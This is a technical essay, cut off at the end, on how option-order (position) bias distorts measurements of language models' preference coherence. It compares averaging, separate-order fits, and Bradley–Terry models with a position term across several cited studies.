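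Letting models answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks but caused new errors on others. In questions about incomplete rankings, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at spotting comparisons that the ranking left undecided, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to say there was not enough information when there was.

These questions concern a stranger's preferences, which the prompt supplies, and a model could fail at them while reporting its own preferences accurately. But the models fell back on choosing the bundle with the best item, a rule that gives the same answer in either order. If a model filled gaps in its own preferences with a rule like that, its choice would not depend on the order, and the average over both orders would be close to 0 or 1. Order effects can therefore reveal a missing preference only when the model chooses by position instead.

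## Which coherence measures averaging raises, lowers or leaves alone

An order-dependent pair enters the analysis as a single average between 0.25 and 0.75, whatever causes the order dependence. How much that average lowers a model's apparent coherence depends on the measure. Mazeika and colleagues mainly use average confidence, cycle probability and held-out accuracy. Averaging tends to make a position-biased model look worse on confidence and cycles. Its effect on accuracy depends on how researchers score ties, and in some cases averaging makes incoherent answers look coherent.

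### Average confidence

If m is the order-averaged probability for a pair, the model's confidence on that pair is the larger of m and 1 - m. Average confidence is the mean over all pairs.

If the model favours the same option in both orders, its confidence after averaging equals the mean of its confidences in the two orders. If its choice changes with the order, averaging lowers the confidence below that mean. The model that chose the kayak with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other has confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, which have a mean of 0.8, but its confidence after averaging is only 0.6.

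A model that always picks the option labelled "A" has a confidence of 100 percent in each order and 50 percent after averaging. Averaging is the cautious choice here, because a researcher who used only one order would report that the model is perfectly decisive.

Mazeika and colleagues report an average confidence of 90.3 percent for GPT-4o and 58.7 percent for their simulated random model. The random model scores above 50 percent because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly, and the more frequent side gets 58.8 percent of them on average. A model that always answers "A" splits every pair ten to ten and scores 50 percent, so it appears less decisive than the random model.

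### Cycle probability

To measure transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sample triads (sets of three outcomes) and compute the probability that the model's choices form a cycle. They do not print a formula. The usual one treats the three choices as independent draws:

$$\Pr(\text{cycle}) = p_{xy}\,p_{yz}\,p_{zx} + (1-p_{xy})(1-p_{yz})(1-p_{zx})$$

Here p with the subscript xy is the order-averaged probability of choosing x over y, and likewise for the other pairs.

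If all three averages are 0.5, the score is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. A model that is exactly indifferent among three outcomes therefore gets the same score as one choosing at random, even though its preferences are transitive. Two ties give 0.25 whatever the third probability is. So the noiseless model that always preferred the kayak to the parrot, but let position decide both comparisons with the horse, also scores 0.25.

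The next table compares three simple models, using their exact probabilities rather than samples. "One listing" means that the researcher lists the options in each pair in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order.

| What the model does | Confidence, one listing | Confidence, averaged | Cycles, one listing | Cycles, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
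| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Follows a ranking | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If the options in each pair are listed alphabetically, a model that always picks the first one ranks them in alphabetical order, which is perfectly transitive. Averaging over both orders exposes this, so it is again the cautious choice.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the probability of a cycle falls sharply as models get larger, to below 1 percent for the largest. The NeurIPS version gives the base-10 logarithm of this probability as -1.61 for GPT-4o, or about 2.5 percent, so the claim must refer to other models. For the random model it gives -0.484, or about 33 percent. The usual formula gives 25 percent, so the researchers may have calculated the probability differently.

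A model can have a low cycle probability even if many of its pairs are order-dependent. Suppose its utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and position decides every pair whose utilities differ by less than h. These pairs make up a share 2h - h² of all pairs. A triad's cycle probability is 0.25 if position decides at least two of its pairs, which happens in a share 6h² - 6h³ of triads, and 0 otherwise. With h = 0.085, position decides 16 percent of the pairs, but the average cycle probability is only 1 percent.

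### Held-out accuracy and the treatment of ties

Held-out accuracy measures only whether the fitted utilities predict the right winner, so a pair that splits 11 to 9 counts as much as one that splits 20 to 0. Mazeika and colleagues do not say how they scored pairs that split 10 to 10, but the random model's accuracy of 50.3 percent suggests that they either left these ties out or assigned each one to an option arbitrarily. Twenty coin tosses split evenly 17.6 percent of the time, so the random model would have scored about 41 percent if they had counted every tie as an error, and about 59 percent if they had counted every tie as a success.

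GPT-4o's accuracy of 92.0 percent means different things under these two rules. If the researchers picked winners for tied pairs arbitrarily, the utilities would match about half of them by chance, so ties on 16 percent of the held-out pairs could explain the whole 8 percent error. If the researchers left ties out, the utilities picked the wrong winner on 8 percent of the remaining pairs, and the accuracy doesn't show how many pairs tied.

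The scoring rule can matter more than the quality of the ranking. Suppose a researcher holds out 100 pairs. On 70 of them, the model gives the same option in 95 percent of its answers. On 15 it favours one option by 55 to 45, and the other 15 are exact ties. A fitted ranking picks the right winner on 69 of the clear pairs and 9 of the near-ties. Its score could be any of these:

| Scoring rule | Score |
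|---|---|
| Leave out ties and near-ties | 98.6% |
| Leave out exact ties only | 91.8% |
| Assign exact ties arbitrarily | 85.5% |
| Count individual answers instead of winners | 80.8% |

Leaving out near-ties raises the score because the ranking makes most of its mistakes on those pairs. Counting individual answers lowers it because even a correct prediction misses the answers that went the other way. With this method, a ranking can't score higher than the model's average confidence on the held-out pairs.

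### A replication with high accuracy and no effect on effort

The June 2026 study *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reproduced the high accuracy with newer models. It fitted utilities for seven models in each of four domains: lives saved by religion, lives saved by country, animals saved by species, and political policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 over these 28 fits and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000.

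Accuracy was highest for religion, at 0.986 on average, and lowest for policies, at 0.921. This is probably partly because the religion outcomes include numbers of people saved. For all seven models, the three highest-ranked religion outcomes each save 1,000 people and the three lowest each save one. A rule of saving more people would predict many of these choices without any information about how the model values different religions, and there is no similarly simple rule for policies.

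Ties matter more in this study than in the original, because at temperature 0 every order-dependent pair is an exact tie. The paper does not specify how the researchers scored ties, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro's utilities scored 1.000 on the 701 held-out pairs about religion. Labeling ties arbitrarily would almost certainly have produced some errors, so either the model had practically no ties there or the researchers left them out.

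If the researchers left ties out, the mean of 0.944 applies only to pairs with a winner. If 20 percent of the held-out pairs tied, giving each tie half credit would lower the mean to 0.855. If they instead picked winners for the ties arbitrarily, and the utilities matched half of those picks, at most about 11 percent of the pairs could have tied.

The study then tested these utilities as incentives by promising each model an outcome it ranked high or low if its text won a competition. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Three other language models compared the texts in both orders without seeing the promises.

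The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 percent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties, which the study left out of the win rate. Counting each tie as half a win would bring the figure closer to 50 percent.

Telling the models directly to make an effort improved their writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, and those texts won 76.8 percent of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the writing worse, with a win rate of 40.5 percent against texts written for a competition that promised nothing. Insensitive judges, or models that ignored the promised outcomes altogether, are therefore unlikely to explain the null result.

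Mazeika and colleagues found a closer connection between utilities and behaviour in a different test. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The questions list no options, so position can't affect the answers, though it may affect the fitted utilities they are compared with. The two results are compatible, because a ranking can predict what a model will say it would choose even if the model doesn't work harder to get it. High held-out accuracy is evidence that choices are consistent, whether or not they have position bias, but it isn't evidence of motivation.

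### When two cycles average to a ranking

So far, averaging has mostly made position-biased models look less coherent. It can also do the opposite. Consider three outcomes, a, b and c, with these invented probabilities:

| Choice | Earlier-named item first | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| b over c | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| a over c | 0.4 | 0.988 | 0.694 |

When the earlier-named item comes first, the model favours a over b, b over c, and c over a. When the order is reversed, it favours b over a, a over c, and c over b. The preferences form a cycle in both orders, but the averages rank a above b and b above c.

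An equal-variance Thurstonian model, which predicts a choice from the utility gap divided by the noise, also fits the averages to three decimal places. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 0.253, so the two steps from a to c add up to 0.507, which predicts a probability of 0.694.

The usual measures respond as follows:

| Measure | Earlier-named item first | Reversed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
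| Average confidence | 73.3% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Cycle probability | 0.400 | 0.358 | 0.221 |
| Most winners that any ranking can predict | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Averaging lowers the cycle probability from well above 0.25, the value for coin flips, to slightly below it, and a ranking can then predict every winner. The drop in confidence is the only sign of a problem, and a model with weak but coherent preferences would have the same confidence.

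A constant position bonus can't produce this example. It can cause a cycle in one listing if a is slightly worse than b and b slightly worse than c, because a bonus for coming first may reverse both small gaps but not the larger one between a and c. But in the reversed listing the better item always comes first, so the bonus reinforces the ranking.

If the model's underlying utilities are consistent, a cycle can appear in both listings only if the position effect outweighs the utilities in all three comparisons and changes direction between them. In the example, position favours the first item in two comparisons and the second item in the comparison of a with c.

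This effect could come from the reversal that Yin and colleagues found, in which models tended to pick the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. Suppose b is slightly better than a and c. If the pairs that include b count as good and the pair of a and c counts as poor, the model's choices can form a cycle in both listings. Yin and colleagues compared only options of similar quality, so their results do not show whether such triads occur. Such triads are also unlikely to be common in a model with high average confidence, since the averages for all three pairs must be between 0.25 and 0.75.

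A stricter measure largely avoids the problem. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two moral violations is worse. It then tests whether a single ranking of seven principles predicts every choice with at least a minimum probability, which is 0.5 in its weak utility model and 0.9 in its high certainty model. The averages in the example pass the weak test, although neither listing passes it alone.

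With a minimum of 0.9, averaging can't make a model pass if its ranking reverses with the option order, because the average reaches 0.9 only when the probability is at least 0.8 in each order. Any minimum above 0.75 rules out such reversals, but a single tie is then enough for a model to fail.

Averaging can also create a cycle of preferences that appears in neither order. Suppose that in one order the model chooses a over b with probability 0.9, b over c with 0.9 and a over c with 0.55, which ranks a first and c last. In the other order the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which ranks c first and b last. The averages are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.325, so the model appears to favour a over b, b over c, and c over a. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* makes the same point about models that switch between several coherent rankings, drawing on a long-known result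 about combining people's votes.

### What improvement with model size can show

Mazeika and colleagues compared each measure with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Confidence and held-out accuracy rose with the score (correlations of 0.873 and 0.756), while the logarithm of the cycle probability fell (-0.787). They infer from the rise in confidence that order effects become rare in larger models.

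The rise can't show whether position bias fell or random answering did. In this invented example, content completely decides some pairs, and either position or chance decides the rest:

| Model | Decided by content | Decided by position | Decided at random | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with position bias | 40% | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Small model that often guesses | 40% | 0% | 60% | 70% |
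| Large model | 80% | 20% | 0% | 90% |

Average confidence rises from 70 percent in either small model to 90 percent in the large one, assuming many answers per pair. Position decides a third as many pairs in the large model as in the small model that has a position bias. But the large model has more position bias than the small model that guesses.

The high figure still limits how many pairs position can decide in the large model, but the low figure sets no minimum for the small model's bias. Mazeika and colleagues would need to plot the position effect against model size to find out which kind of error declined, and their raw answers allow this. Using MMLU adds a smaller complication, because a bias towards one letter that is strong enough to override a model's knowledge would lower both its MMLU score and its averaged confidence, which would strengthen the correlation between them.

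*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to separating the causes. It measured cycles and preference strength in 20 models, using Quora questions and work tasks from the GDPval benchmark. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of -0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). The study counted cycles in the models' observed choices, so, as it notes, position bias affects the count.

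The researchers then removed models with a strong position bias, those that gave one position a win probability of about 0.76 or more. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened only to -0.60 among the 14 remaining models, although the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was only -0.25 and not significant. According to the study, weak models with strong position biases and many cycles may have inflated the original GDPval result.

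That is some evidence that declining position bias accounts for part of the apparent growth in coherence, at least on GDPval. But with only 13 models, a correlation of -0.25 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly -0.70 to 0.35, so the remaining trend could be as strong as the one on Quora or absent.

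## Methods that keep the two orders apart

*AI Revealed Preferences* dealt with strong position bias in one of its checks by removing the most biased models. A researcher who has asked each pair in both orders can keep every model and analyse p1 and p2 without averaging them. There are four ways to do this, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a model values a kayak at 1, a horse at 0.5 and a parrot at 0 on the log-odds scale, and adds a position bonus of 0.75 to whichever option comes first:

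| Choice | p1 | p2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over horse | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Horse over parrot | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Kayak over parrot | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

### Ranking only the pairs on which both orders agree

The simplest method ranks one option above another if the model favours it in both orders, a relation called both-order agreement. Otherwise, the pair stays unranked. In the example, the kayak ranks above the parrot, and the horse is unranked against either. The result is a partial ranking, with no information about how strong the preferences are.

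The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel present a similar idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They consider people whose choices change with circumstances that should not affect what is good for them, such as the order of a menu. Their unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances.

Bernheim and Rangel's relation can't contain a cycle. If it put the kayak above the horse, the horse above the parrot and the parrot above the kayak, someone offered all three could choose none of them, but people do choose something. This argument relies on choices from sets of three, and preference studies usually offer two options at a time. Both-order agreement can therefore form a cycle, unless the model has consistent utilities and position adds equal and opposite amounts in the two orders.

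Chance can also produce agreement. A model that chooses between the two options at random, asked ten times in each order, will favour the same option in both orders on 28 percent of pairs. Requiring the same option to be chosen at least eight times out of ten in each order cuts this to 0.6 percent, but also discards real preferences. A model that picks one option 70 percent of the time in either order would meet the stricter rule on only 15 percent of pairs.

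Repeating some questions word for word shows how much of the disagreement between the two orders is noise. Denney and DiGiuseppe replayed 493 requests and got the same winner 98.6 percent of the time. Swapping the options changed the winner in almost 9 percent of their comparisons, so most of those changes came from the order.

A researcher then has to decide what the unranked pairs mean. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies the same problem in groups of people. Suppose 90 out of 100 people would pick the kayak over the horse if the kayak came first, and 30 would if it came second. If order only ever pushes people towards the first option, 30 of them pick the kayak either way, 10 pick the horse either way, and the other 60 pick whichever comes first.

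Of the 40 consistent people, 75 percent prefer the kayak. Among all 100, the share could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. The order-averaged figure, 60 percent, is correct only if half of the 60 order-dependent people prefer the kayak. Goldin and Reck conclude that recovering the preferences of the whole population requires knowing how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to framing.

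*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that, over four sets of comparisons, order decided 42 percent of the items that involved the judging model's own text and 41 percent of the others. The models favoured their own text slightly less than other models' text, by 0.026 over all items and 0.025 over the items on which both orders agreed. Leaving out the order-dependent items made almost no difference to this average, though it can change a single result a great deal.

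### Fitting each order separately

A researcher who wants a full ranking can split the answers into two sets, with each pair of options in one order in the first set and the reverse order in the second, and fit a utility function to each set. The differences between the two fits show how much the order matters. Each fit has its own arbitrary scale, so the comparison should use rankings, correlations or exchange rates, not the raw utilities.

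Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this method with hotel rooms. They asked three models to make 240 choices between two rooms on a user's behalf, then swapped the rooms and asked again. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and several extras. From each set of answers they calculated how many Hong Kong dollars a night the model would pay for each feature:

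| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B, original / swapped | GPT-4o, original / swapped | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 |

The value of the view estimated from Llama's choices is more than twice as high in one listing as in the other, while Gemini's figures are fairly stable. Averaging Llama's two figures would hide this difference. But 240 choices are too few to estimate every value precisely. In GPT-4o's first fit, the effect of the view was not statistically significant, so the rise from 116 to 365 may be weak evidence of an order effect. Rewording the questions also changed Llama's valuations a lot, so order is only one reason to distrust the figure for the view.

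The method fails when a model chooses by position alone. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first room, so its choices can't be used to estimate its hotel preferences. Reusens and colleagues found similar problems in other small models and excluded those models, so their published valuations cover only models for which the method worked.

A high correlation between the two fits can also be misleading. Denney and DiGiuseppe's scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982, compared with 0.999 when they repeated the same requests. Each score combines many comparisons, and if a statement comes first in about half of them, most of the position effect cancels within each listing. The two sets of scores can then correlate strongly even if order decides many of the close pairs.

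### The fixed-listing trap

Analysing one order at a time is risky if the researcher always lists the lower-numbered outcome first. A model that always picks the first option then looks perfectly decisive and transitive, as it would with an alphabetical listing. A ranking fitted to its answers will predict every held-out answer, but only because the ranking reproduces the researcher's numbering.

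A transitivity test on that listing alone cannot reveal the mistake. The reversed listing produces an equally perfect ranking in the opposite direction, and the mistake can be detected only by comparing the two.

Weaker biases distort the fit in the same way. Suppose the researcher numbers the kayak 1, the horse 2 and the parrot 3. A fit to the listing with lower numbers first puts the kayak about 2.1 above the parrot, when the real gap is 1. A fit to the reversed listing gives all three the same value. With N outcomes and every pair included, a least-squares fit to the log-odds shifts the value of outcome number i by

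$$\frac{b\,(N+1-2i)}{N}$$

where b is the position bonus. With 50 outcomes and a bonus of 0.75, the first outcome gains 0.735 and the last loses 0.735. The reversed listing produces the opposite shifts.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses a fixed listing of this kind in one of its checks, which it runs in both directions. One of its tasks asks which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, and the study numbers the isotopes from longest-lived to shortest-lived. The first option is therefore always correct when the lower number comes first. A model that always picked the first option would get every answer right in that listing and every answer wrong in the reversed one.

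A safer design is to randomize the order of the two outcomes separately for each pair, then ask about every pair again in the reverse order. A model that always picks the first option will form a cycle in about a quarter of triads in each round, so it no longer looks coherent in either.

### A Bradley–Terry model with a position term

A third method uses all the answers in a single fit and estimates the position bonus together with the utilities. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one score and predicts choices from the logistic function of the score difference. Adding a position term gives the equations that Cai and colleagues use, with the gap in value written as a difference between two scores:

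$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = u_x-u_y+b, \qquad \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = u_x-u_y-b$$

where u is an option's score. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to order effects of this kind in 1977. In terms of odds, coming first multiplies x's chances against y by a fixed factor, and coming second divides them by it. A statistician could use the same term for home advantage in football.

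The method takes every answer, with a record of which option came first, and estimates a score for each option and one number for the position bias. In the kayak example, the log-odds for the kayak over the horse are 1.25 in one order and -0.25 in the other. Half their sum is 0.5, the real gap, and half their difference is 0.75, the position bonus. The other two pairs give the same bonus, and the method recovers all three values exactly.

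Cai and colleagues prove that if there is any position bias and three options are all compared with one another, the averaged probabilities almost never fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score. The mismatch is small when the bias is small. With a position bonus of 3, however, averaging shrinks a gap of 2 to 0.54 and a gap of 4 to 1.86. If three options are spaced 2 apart, the two smaller gaps add up to 1.07 after averaging, but comparing the first and last options directly gives 1.86.

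The position term also helps when the orders are unbalanced. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 models in both orders. In a test with five order-sensitive judges and 95 percent of the comparisons from one order, a pooled ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices. Fits with a position term stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight simulated judges that chose by position alone.

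### When the data can separate position from value

If a study always lists certain products first, their high scores could come from the products themselves or from their position. Cai and colleagues give an exact condition for separating the two. The comparisons must connect all the options, directly or through other options, and must contain at least one closed loop whose order total is not zero. As you go round the loop from option to option, each comparison adds 1 to the total if the option you are leaving came first and subtracts 1 if it came second.

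The condition works because the differences in value around a loop must add up to zero. Only the position effects remain, so the log-odds around the loop add up to b times the order total. The shortest loop is one pair asked in both orders. Going from the kayak to the horse with the kayak first gives log-odds of 1.25, and going back with the horse first gives 0.25. The sum is 1.5 and the order total is 2, so b is 0.75.

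In principle, then, a researcher needs to ask only one pair in both orders if the other comparisons connect all the options. A study that asks no pair in both orders can also meet the condition. In the fixed listing of the kayak, the horse and the parrot, the loop's log-odds of 1.25, 1.25 and -1.75 add up to 0.75 and its order total is 1, which again gives the correct bonus of 0.75.

But that calculation assumes the bonus is the same for all three pairs, which a single listing can't confirm. It also fails for a model that always picks the first option, because the log-odds are then infinite. A huge position bonus and a very steep ranking fit such a model's answers equally well, so a fixed listing still can't show which one produced them.

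Some designs fail the condition no matter how many answers the researcher collects. Suppose a shop compares its own products only with rival products and always lists its own first. Every loop alternates between the two groups, so the order total is always zero. Adding 1 to the score of every shop product and subtracting 1 from the position bonus leaves every prediction unchanged.

A position term can't remove biases that stay with an option when it moves. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons can identify the position term but cannot separate an item's quality from a bias towards a fixed feature such as elaborate wording. In 48 sets of real judgements, changing the assumed size of that bias did not change how well the statistical model fitted. Their remedy is to show the same content in plain and elaborate versions.

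The prompts in the hotel study described club access at length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues removed those details, the amount Llama 3.3 70B would pay for access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Swapping the two rooms would not have revealed this effect, because the longer description moved with the room.

### Twenty models, with one intercept each

*AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a position term to the choices of 20 language models from ten companies. Each language model chose between two questions or two work tasks and then had to start on the one it chose. The study gave each one 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of tasks, with the options in random order, and estimated a separate position intercept for each language model on each set.

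The study reports the intercepts in Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings. An advantage of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The table gives some of the intercepts, followed by the chance that the model would pick the first of two options it valued equally:

| Model | Quora questions | GDPval work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +483 (94%) | +964 (99.6%) |
| Mistral Large | -244 (20%) | +716 (98%) |
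| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -263 (18%) | -639 (2%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | -374 (10%) | +5 (51%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -284 (16%) | +196 (76%) |
| GPT-5.4 | -62 (41%) | -78 (39%) |

Six models had an intercept of at least 200 points in either direction on the questions, and seven did on the work tasks. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points on each set, while the others averaged 230 on the questions and 417 on the work tasks. The study suggests that reasoning may let a model consider both options more fully.

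Fitting an intercept corrects the estimates for bias, but it can't restore the information lost to the bias. When Llama 3.3 70B compares two equally attractive work tasks, the bias makes its choice almost certain in advance. For such close pairs, its 720 answers carry about as much information about its preferences as 11 answers from an unbiased model, so its scores are much less certain than one would expect from the number of comparisons.

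The design also meets only part of Cai and colleagues' condition. It divides the questions into 20 groups and compares them only within each group. The loops inside each group are enough to estimate the intercept, but the groups are not connected, so the relative scores of questions in different groups depend on a statistical penalty that pulls all scores towards zero. The study acknowledges this and measures coherence and preference strength using only comparisons within groups.

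The study calculates preference strength from the fitted scores, which already exclude the effect of position. More capable models had stronger preferences on the work tasks (a correlation of 0.55) as well as on the questions. This is better evidence than a rise in averaged confidence, which a decline in position bias alone could produce. The study could not remove position in the same way from its other trend, the fall in cycles with capability, because fitted scores always form a ranking and so cannot contain a cycle, however inconsistent the model's answers are.

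The study argues that it should not matter whether a cycle comes from position bias or inconsistent utilities, because the choices are incoherent either way. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but the cause does matter when testing whether a model has consistent values that position sometimes overrides. A model with a perfectly consistent ranking and a strong position bias can produce many cycles when the option order is random.

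A single intercept also assumes that position has the same effect on every pair. Suppose being listed first adds 2 to an option's log-odds of being chosen when both tasks are attractive and subtracts 2 when both are unattractive, a reversal like the one Yin and colleagues found with wall colours. If there are equal numbers of attractive and unattractive pairs, the fitted intercept is close to zero. The model would seem unbiased, even though position would give one of two equally preferred options an 88 percent chance of being chosen in every pair.

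The published intercepts suggest this concern is real. For 11 of the 20 models, the intercept had opposite signs on the two sets, although a few of these values were too close to zero for the sign to mean much. If a model's bias can reverse between questions and work tasks, it may also vary within each set. DeepSeek V3's intercept of +5 on the work tasks could mean that the model had almost no bias there, or that biases in opposite directions cancelled out.

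Variable bias would also distort the scores, because an option that came first in the pairs with the strongest bonus would look better than it is. Presenting each pair in both orders would let the researchers calculate half the difference in log-odds for every pair and check whether the results cluster around one value. If they do not, a separate intercept for each type of pair would be more accurate than one for the whole set. Judging from the counts, each pair seems to have appeared only once. If so, the existing data do not allow this check for individual pairs.

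### Putting a price on a position

While discussing *Utility Engineering* with Mazeika, Nostalgebraist suggested treating the favoured position as something the model values and working out what it is worth, instead of averaging the position effect away. Nostalgebraist guessed that the position would be worth a great deal of money, or many lives.

When Mazeika asked how this would work, nostalgebraist proposed making two copies of every outcome, so that "a kayak as option A" and "a kayak as option B" would have separate utilities. The 500 outcomes in the original study would become 1,000, and the fit would use the answers from both orders. The difference between the two kayak utilities would be the value of the position, and comparing it with the utilities of sums of money would put a price on that position.

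The proposal is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model with a position term. Suppose the two copies of x have utilities of m + h and m - h, where m is the average value of the outcome and h is half the advantage of being option A. In a Bradley–Terry version, the log-odds are then

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = m_x-m_y+(h_x+h_y), \qquad \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = m_x-m_y-(h_x+h_y)$$

The position bonus for a pair is the sum of the two outcomes' h values. If h is the same for every outcome, this is the model with one intercept. If h is positive for good outcomes and negative for poor ones, the method can represent a language model that favours the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. The method needs at least three outcomes, because with two, no chain of comparisons connects the two copies of the same outcome.

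Nostalgebraist noted that a model may favour option A in one question and option B in another, which is a problem for the two copies. The separate h values account for this if the favoured position depends on the outcomes individually, but not if it depends on something specific to the pair. Nostalgebraist therefore suggested labelling the copies by whether the outcome was in the position the model favoured in that comparison.

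This version has a statistical problem, because the researcher uses the same answers to identify the favoured position and to estimate its value. Even a model that chooses between the positions at random, with equal probability, will pick one more often by chance. With ten answers in each order, the position labelled as favoured would get 58.8 percent of them on average, so the model would seem to value it. The researcher could avoid this by using half the answers to identify the favoured position and the other half to estimate its value.

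The earlier choice between saving a life and receiving $30 gives an idea of how large the effect of order can be. The average of GPT-4o-mini's two log-odds, 5.4, is the estimated gap in value between the life and the money. Half the difference between the two log-odds is -6.1, so coming second counted for slightly more than the gap between a life and $30. The same model gave different probabilities on other calls, so these figures illustrate the calculation but are not a reliable estimate of the effect.

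Nostalgebraist later doubted the idea, saying that Mazeika's argument about expressing neutrality in a forced choice made sense. But if order effects only break exact ties, any real improvement to the other option should outweigh the favoured position, so the smallest improvement that changes the model's choice should be close to zero. Needing a large improvement would count against exact indifference, though either a position bonus or a preferential gap could explain it. Measuring the improvement needed would therefore help to test Mazeika's argument.

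## What coherence remains when each order is analysed alone

Running the coherence tests on each order separately is the most direct way to find out how much coherence depends on averaging. Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young did this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, published in September 2026. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks ask which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life, and these have correct answers. The other two ask which joke is funnier and which pedestrian a runaway car should hit.

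Each task has 1,225 pairs. The models received every pair in both orders and under four versions of the instructions: two wordings of the question, each with and without an assigned role ("You are a professional comedian"). Each combination was repeated several times.

### A test for a single ranking

The study tests strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks the kayak over the horse 80 percent of the time and the horse over the parrot 70 percent of the time, it should pick the kayak over the parrot at least 80 percent of the time. If it does so only 65 percent of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The preferences would form a cycle only if that figure were below 50 percent, meaning the model favoured the parrot over the kayak.

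The researchers rank the items by how often each wins overall, then average the shortfall over all triples:

$$D = \text{mean of } \max\big(\max(p_{xy},\,p_{yz}) - p_{xz},\ 0\big)$$

where x ranks above y and y above z. A triple with no shortfall counts as zero.

Even a perfectly consistent model will show some shortfalls by chance if it answers each question only a few times. To estimate how many, the researchers fit a curve that predicts the probability of each choice from the difference between the two items' overall win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as a larger difference never lowers the probability. They simulate 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and subtract the average simulated D from the observed one. The remainder is the excess that a single ranking with random noise does not explain. The curve is an approximation, which could matter for a very small excess but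 hardly for a large one.

When all the answers were pooled, the test rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking for nearly every combination of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

### The same test in eight groups

A cycle like this could come from mixing answers given under different conditions. The researchers therefore divided the answers into eight groups, one for each combination of instructions and order, and repeated the whole test in each group. The excess was positive and statistically significant in every group, for all 27 combinations of model and task that they report. The table gives the median of the eight groups:

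| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.0002 | not reported |

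For Gemma 3 12B on moral dilemmas, the average shortfall was 8.6 percentage points larger than a single ranking would produce. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was detectable but far too small to matter. Gemma 4 31B, which is newer and larger than Gemma 3 12B, did better on all four tasks. But Qwen 3.6 35B did worse than Qwen 2.5 14B on moral dilemmas, so newer and larger models are not always more consistent.

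These results do not directly refute the utility model in *Utility Engineering*. Strong stochastic transitivity follows from a single ranking only if every item has the same amount of noise, and the paper gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose the kayak, the horse and the parrot have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 2. The kayak then beats the horse 96 percent of the time but beats the parrot only 69 percent of the time. These probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from a Thurstonian model.

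The test does apply to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, which fixes every variance at 1. True cycles, such as GPT-OSS 20B's choice among the three pedestrians, contradict both versions of the model. The published table doesn't separate cycles from milder shortfalls.

### Position bias inside a fixed listing

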